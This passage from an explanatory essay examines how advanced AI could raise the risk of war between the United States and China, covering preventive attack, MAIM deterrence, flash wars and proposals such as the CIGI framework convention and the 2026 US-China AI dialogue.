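Patell and Guest raise the opposite possibility, that a small lead could grow into a large one because better AI may speed up the development of still better AI. A comment on Delaney's essay suggests that rivals may not react even then, because advanced AI will mostly look like a harmless commercial product. Its military uses could spread as gradually as those of computers did, without any single event as alarming as the first atomic bomb. That would make a deliberate attack less likely, but a government could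 also notice its weakness late and panic.

### What leaders believe

A government could start a war over an advantage that AI would never have produced. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect from the technology, whether or not they are right. As an example of how such beliefs form, Patell and Guest cite Chinese military researchers who treated AlphaGo, a program from the private company DeepMind that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

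Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compare three scenarios for preventive war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The 80,000 Hours profile emphasizes the other case, in which a country strikes because it is falling behind.

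The worked example suggests why the leader might be the greater danger. A country with a monopoly on AGI would be strong now but would expect to lose much of its advantage when its rival caught up. It would also know what AGI could do, whereas a country trying to prevent a monopoly would have to guess.

In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes from a later version of this research that war becomes more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Telling leaders how much AI could change may therefore make them more willing to attack. But not telling them seems worse, since they would then have to respond to a sudden shift unprepared.

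Patell and Guest find a rival's uncertainty somewhat reassuring. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use one to destroy other states. The rival may also expect to catch up later. Each doubt lowers the expected loss from waiting, as in the worked example. This makes war less likely in the near future, but the doubts could shrink as AI improves.

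Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks a long period of uncertainty is the main danger, because states that cannot judge each other's progress may miscalculate. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could make the world more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Speed is also a problem because the same shift in power is more dangerous when it happens all at once, as the worked example shows. And a fast race need not be transparent, since the leading laboratories already keep their strongest models to themselves.

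### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of preventive action to keep the peace. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no state would make an aggressive bid for dominance through AI because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

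Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an obvious attack, sabotage has to happen before a rival's AI project succeeds, when the evidence is still unclear. Delaney points out that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which programs it runs or how capable they are. Spies inside the leading laboratories could help. Without good information, a government might act too late, or attack a project that posed no great threat.

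Mueller notes that a country may struggle to identify who carried out a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination, and so may be unable to deter such attacks by threatening to retaliate. This makes sabotage more tempting than open war. The same uncertainty could also lead a country to blame its rival for an ordinary breakdown.

Data centres are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026, Iran bombed several Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. But Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, so the bombing is weak evidence that a state would start a war to stop an AI project.

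MAIM could make a government hesitate before trying to dominate its rivals. It is much less convincing as a stable arrangement, because it depends on each side knowing how far the other's AI has advanced and agreeing on what counts as a bid for dominance. If the threat fails to deter a rival, carrying it out means launching a preventive attack that could start a war.

Other strategists want to reduce the incentive to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to the MAIM proposal, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race.

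Assurances run into the commitment problem again. Patell and Guest explain that a country that becomes far more powerful may break its earlier promises, because the gains could far outweigh any damage to its reputation. New leaders may take over, and existing ones may become more aggressive once they can dominate others. Patell and Guest still think promises could help if rivals are uncertain, since a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent an attack.

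### Wars that move too fast

Countries could also stumble into a war that no leader wanted. In 1904 a Russian warship mistook British fishing boats for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire, sinking one and killing two people. War between Britain and Russia seemed imminent, but the two governments had time to settle the dispute.

AI could leave leaders with much less time to make decisions. Armed forces may want it in nuclear command systems because it can process warnings and suggest responses quickly. But Clare warns that AI systems sometimes behave unexpectedly in new environments, and a real nuclear crisis would be very different from anything in their training. AI could also control large groups of autonomous weapons, which might fight too fast for people to supervise.

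Scharre, whose work on arms races Clare used in 2022, raised the possibility of a "flash war" in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. In such a war, opposing automated systems could react to each other so quickly that people would struggle to stop the escalation. No flash war has happened, so the concern is based on how fast these systems can interact.

The record on accidents is more reassuring. False alarms like those of the Cold War have become rarer as monitoring systems have improved. Clare also notes that most wars begin with a deliberate decision. Fearon suggests that AI might even discourage some of those decisions, because commanders who suspect that hackers have broken into their systems will have less confidence in a complicated attack. But in a nuclear crisis the same suspicion could be dangerous, since officers might have only minutes to decide whether a warning system's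 failure was a fault or the start of an attack.

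## What rivals could agree on: Clare's AI governance work from 2023 to 2026

Rivals have reason to look for agreements on AI even while they compete. At the end of his profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare recommends that readers who want to help become experts in one of the riskiest great power relationships, and suggests that US–China AI policy might be a particularly valuable specialism.

He also recommends work on crisis management, such as hotlines between governments. Thomas Schelling's research helped to bring about the hotline between Moscow and Washington after the Cuban missile crisis. Another option is to organise Track II diplomacy, which is talks between unofficial representatives of different countries. These can continue when high tension has closed the official channels. Clare credits such talks with contributing to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States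 and the Soviet Union.

### How hard it is to reduce conflict

Clare is not very hopeful about how much one person can do to prevent great power war. By his rough count, 13,000 people already work on the problem, nearly all of them in the US government. 80,000 Hours had earlier estimated that about 400 people worked on existential risks from advanced AI. Researchers in international relations also disagree about basic questions, such as when deterrence works, so even an influential adviser might not know what to recommend.

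Clare guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biotech catastrophe, by the same amount. But less conflict would lower five risks at once: those from conventional war, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI and weapons nobody has invented yet. Dividing ten by five leaves work on preventing war at a disadvantage of about two to one. He therefore advises people to work on a specific risk unless they would be at least two or three times more effective at preventing war, though he says he could easily be wrong.

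The fivefold benefit holds only if the five risks are about equally large. In Clare's 2022 model, nearly all of the risk came from future weapons, so that benefit would almost disappear. But nobody can make a weapon safer before it exists, so lowering tension may be one of the few ways to reduce that risk in advance.

### Regulation instead of a pause

In October 2023, Clare wrote about slowing down AI without discussing the dangerous relationship between the United States and China. Some campaigners were calling for a halt to AI development, and in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Clare (2023) advised them to ask for strict regulation instead. He took the idea from opponents of housebuilding in England, who campaign to protect the countryside and have helped to shape planning rules that few projects can satisfy.

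Under a similar system for AI, companies would have to prove that a model was safe before releasing it, or even before training it. Clare's list of possible requirements includes independent safety audits, ethics reviews, public reports on risks and compensation for people whose livelihoods suffer from automation. If no company could meet these requirements, development would stop for a while anyway.

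Clare makes no argument about China or about what a rival would do in the meantime, but readers raised the problem in the comments on the post. One pointed out that housing has no significant geopolitical drivers. Another thought that heavy regulation would leave AGI to companies that ignore the law or work in countries that have no such law, and someone replied that the same is true of a pause. That reply is right, and it applies to any burdensome rule that one country adopts alone.

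### A treaty with protocols

The next year, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposed an AI treaty for all countries. Clare and Duncan Cass-Beggs were the lead authors, and Dawn Dimowo and Zaheed Kara, also at CIGI, were co-authors. A framework convention, such as the United Nations climate convention, sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, which countries can negotiate and sign one at a time.

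The treaty would address three challenges:

- Sharing the benefits of AI. Only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe, so many people would have no access to AI tools. Countries could also pay for uses that markets neglect, such as some vaccines, and redistribute part of the profits.
- Reducing global risks, especially the misuse of AI to cause mass harm and the loss of human control over AI systems.
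- Making legitimate decisions about how far to develop AI. At present a few people in a handful of companies make choices that could affect everyone.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want countries to negotiate an AI safety protocol early, because the harm could be catastrophic and there is a small chance it will come within a few years. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Risk to global public safety | Who could develop the system |
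|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Manageable | Developers with a licence that meets common global standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until adequate safety measures exist |

A political council would set the thresholds, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. The joint laboratory would be the only facility allowed to train systems too risky for licensed developers.

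Deciding which tier a system belongs in would be difficult. Regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a nuclear plant to be less than one in 10,000 a year, but nobody can yet measure the risk from an AI model nearly that precisely. Where scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would base decisions on the most cautious estimates, which would also give developers a reason to improve the science. A country that had fallen behind could abuse this rule by insisting on a very cautious estimate for its rival's best system.

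### A great power that stays out or cheats

The protocol could start with a core group of countries, but it would eventually have to cover every country. Members would have to accept monitoring of their AI facilities. If a member cheated, the agency could recommend a response, the adjudicator could propose penalties and the council could impose sanctions.

Members' main tool against outsiders would be control over access to computing power. Cass-Beggs and colleagues imagine a scenario in which AI advances quickly and nobody has found a reliable way to control it. In that case, members would have to stop anyone outside the system from getting the chips or other inputs needed to build dangerous models.

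This would work much better against a small country than against a great power. The United States controls much of the supply chain, and Chinese companies have already found ways around its export controls. Even a successful ban could be dangerous. A great power outside the treaty would lose access to chips while its rivals ran the only laboratory allowed to build the most powerful AI, and such a large, sudden loss of power might lead it to consider a preventive war.

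For countries inside the treaty, the joint laboratory addresses the commitment problem better than a promise would. If rivals build the most powerful AI together, neither has to trust the other to share it later. But the laboratory would have to be in some country, and that country might seize it.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge much of this difficulty. They expect states to face strong incentives to break their commitments, and they leave the details of monitoring and enforcement to further research. Many technologies for tracking computing power worldwide are not ready. They mention military AI only as the subject of a possible later protocol, so the safety protocol would do little about autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command systems.

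The proposal is more useful for showing what an effective treaty would need than for showing that the great powers might sign one. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite as a precedent the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China signed. The declaration recognised serious risks from AI and the need for international collaboration, but it imposed no binding duties.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

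A less ambitious approach is to look for topics the two countries could usefully discuss now. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, searched for them in each country's policies and company documents. Clare was the fourth of eight authors.

In April 2024 the team collected 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line and labelled 430 relevant passages by the risk or governance approach each discussed. Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled their disagreements by discussion.

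They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
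| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that are hard to explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks on AI content; model evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Some of the moderate grades cover wide differences. For example, both countries' documents mention dangerous chemicals, but in different ways. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addresses how much an AI system would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A safety test by a Chinese state-linked think tank classes hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. One version of a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but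 the drafters later removed the reference.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend different topics for different groups:

- The two governments should discuss how to test models for capabilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced AI away from dangerous non-state actors.
- Standards bodies should work on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, but only for the safety of commercial products.
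- The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that works on tracing the origin of digital content, should consider involving Chinese companies.
- Track II talks should cover newer ideas, such as registering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or using AI to test other AI systems.

The study has no category for military use. "Dangerous capabilities" includes help with making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, but not how armed forces should use AI. Siddiqui and colleagues mention an agreement between the two countries to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons, but only as background.

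### Whether similar wording shows a willingness to cooperate

The grades depend heavily on the researchers' judgement, and the team did not calculate inter-coder reliability, a measure of how often people working separately label the same passage the same way. There were also about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and they came from a different mix of sources. The executive branch produced 161 of the 189 American passages (85%), while companies produced 115 of the 241 Chinese passages (48%). Some of the apparent agreement or disagreement between the countries may therefore really be between a government and an industry.

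Much of the American material came from Biden's order, which Donald Trump rescinded after the team finished its analysis. Siddiqui and colleagues expect some policies to continue, including export controls and American involvement in global standards. But the order was their main source for American views on several other topics, such as reporting requirements for developers of very large models, so the overlap in 2026 could be smaller than they found.

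Even a perfect match would not show that the countries want to cooperate. The team left out international declarations to study what each country tells its own people, and a government can want reliable AI at home without caring whether its rival has it. Some shared worries could set the two against each other. Both countries want to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers a trained AI system runs on, but each may suspect the other of stealing them. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this problem by suggesting that the governments focus on criminals and other non-state actors, whom both have reason to fear.

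Controls on data and computing power, one of the things a treaty would most need, are also in the bottom group for agreement. The safety protocol that Clare co-wrote in 2024 relies on them. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that common ground is not necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable. Their results are more useful for choosing a first topic of conversation than for predicting a deal. Cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear safety during the Cold War supports their view that such conversations are possible.

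### The International AI Safety Report

Clare then worked on a much larger attempt to establish common ground, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the project, Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers, and more than 100 experts contributed.

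In a chapter on risk management, they write that governments increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important. Countries may then have to choose between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that could slow it down, particularly if they think others aren't doing the same. This resembles Clare's earlier argument that international tension makes technology more dangerous, but it is worded more cautiously and doesn't estimate the added risk.

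Bengio and colleagues deliberately limit the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of general-purpose AI, and they leave out several subjects covered in the 2025 edition, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The report has chapters on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, but none on military use or war between states.

None of this shows what Clare now thinks about war. The writers jointly controlled the report's content, Bengio was ultimately responsible for it, and it carries a disclaimer that it may not represent the views of any particular contributor. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations. Clare's solo posts are much better evidence of his opinions, although they are older.

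The project had some success as an exercise in cooperation. China is listed among the countries and organisations that nominated members of its expert advisory panel, though the United States is not. Many contributors work at American universities, and two senior advisers are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Researchers in the two countries can evidently work on a shared account of the risks even if their governments don't agree on what to do about them.

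### Official talks in 2026

Fudan University traces official dialogue on AI between the United States and China to a presidential summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials from both countries later met in Geneva, and Biden and Xi Jinping reached the agreement on nuclear weapons decisions.

Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Semafor reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to discuss how to keep AI models away from non-state actors. Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended the same topic, though others had the same idea.

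The summit avoided the harder subject of chip export controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China's push for self-sufficiency, which has made relief from the controls less urgent.

Supporters of the talks give different reasons for them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued before the summit that AI belonged on the agenda because people could misuse a powerful model anywhere, whichever country had built it. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials see the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This reason for Washington to attend is also a reason for Beijing to reveal very little. Some sceptics quoted by Semafor think a dialogue could backfire.

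By late September, China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to the United States that month, the governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

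An agreement to exchange views is much weaker than the licences and inspections in the CIGI proposal. It does nothing to reassure a government that expects its rival to become much stronger. If the talks remain tied to trade negotiations, a quarrel over tariffs could end them.

The incident channel looks more useful, and it resembles the hotlines Clare recommends. If an AI system caused a serious failure, a government could ask its rival for an explanation before assuming it was under attack. This would work only if the answer was quick and believable.

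Governments have mostly discussed military AI in separate forums. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and SIPRI reports that since 2023 they have paid more attention to other military uses of AI, both at the United Nations and at a series of summits on responsible military AI. It is unclear from Xinhua's brief announcement whether the new US–China channel will cover incidents involving the two countries' armed forces.
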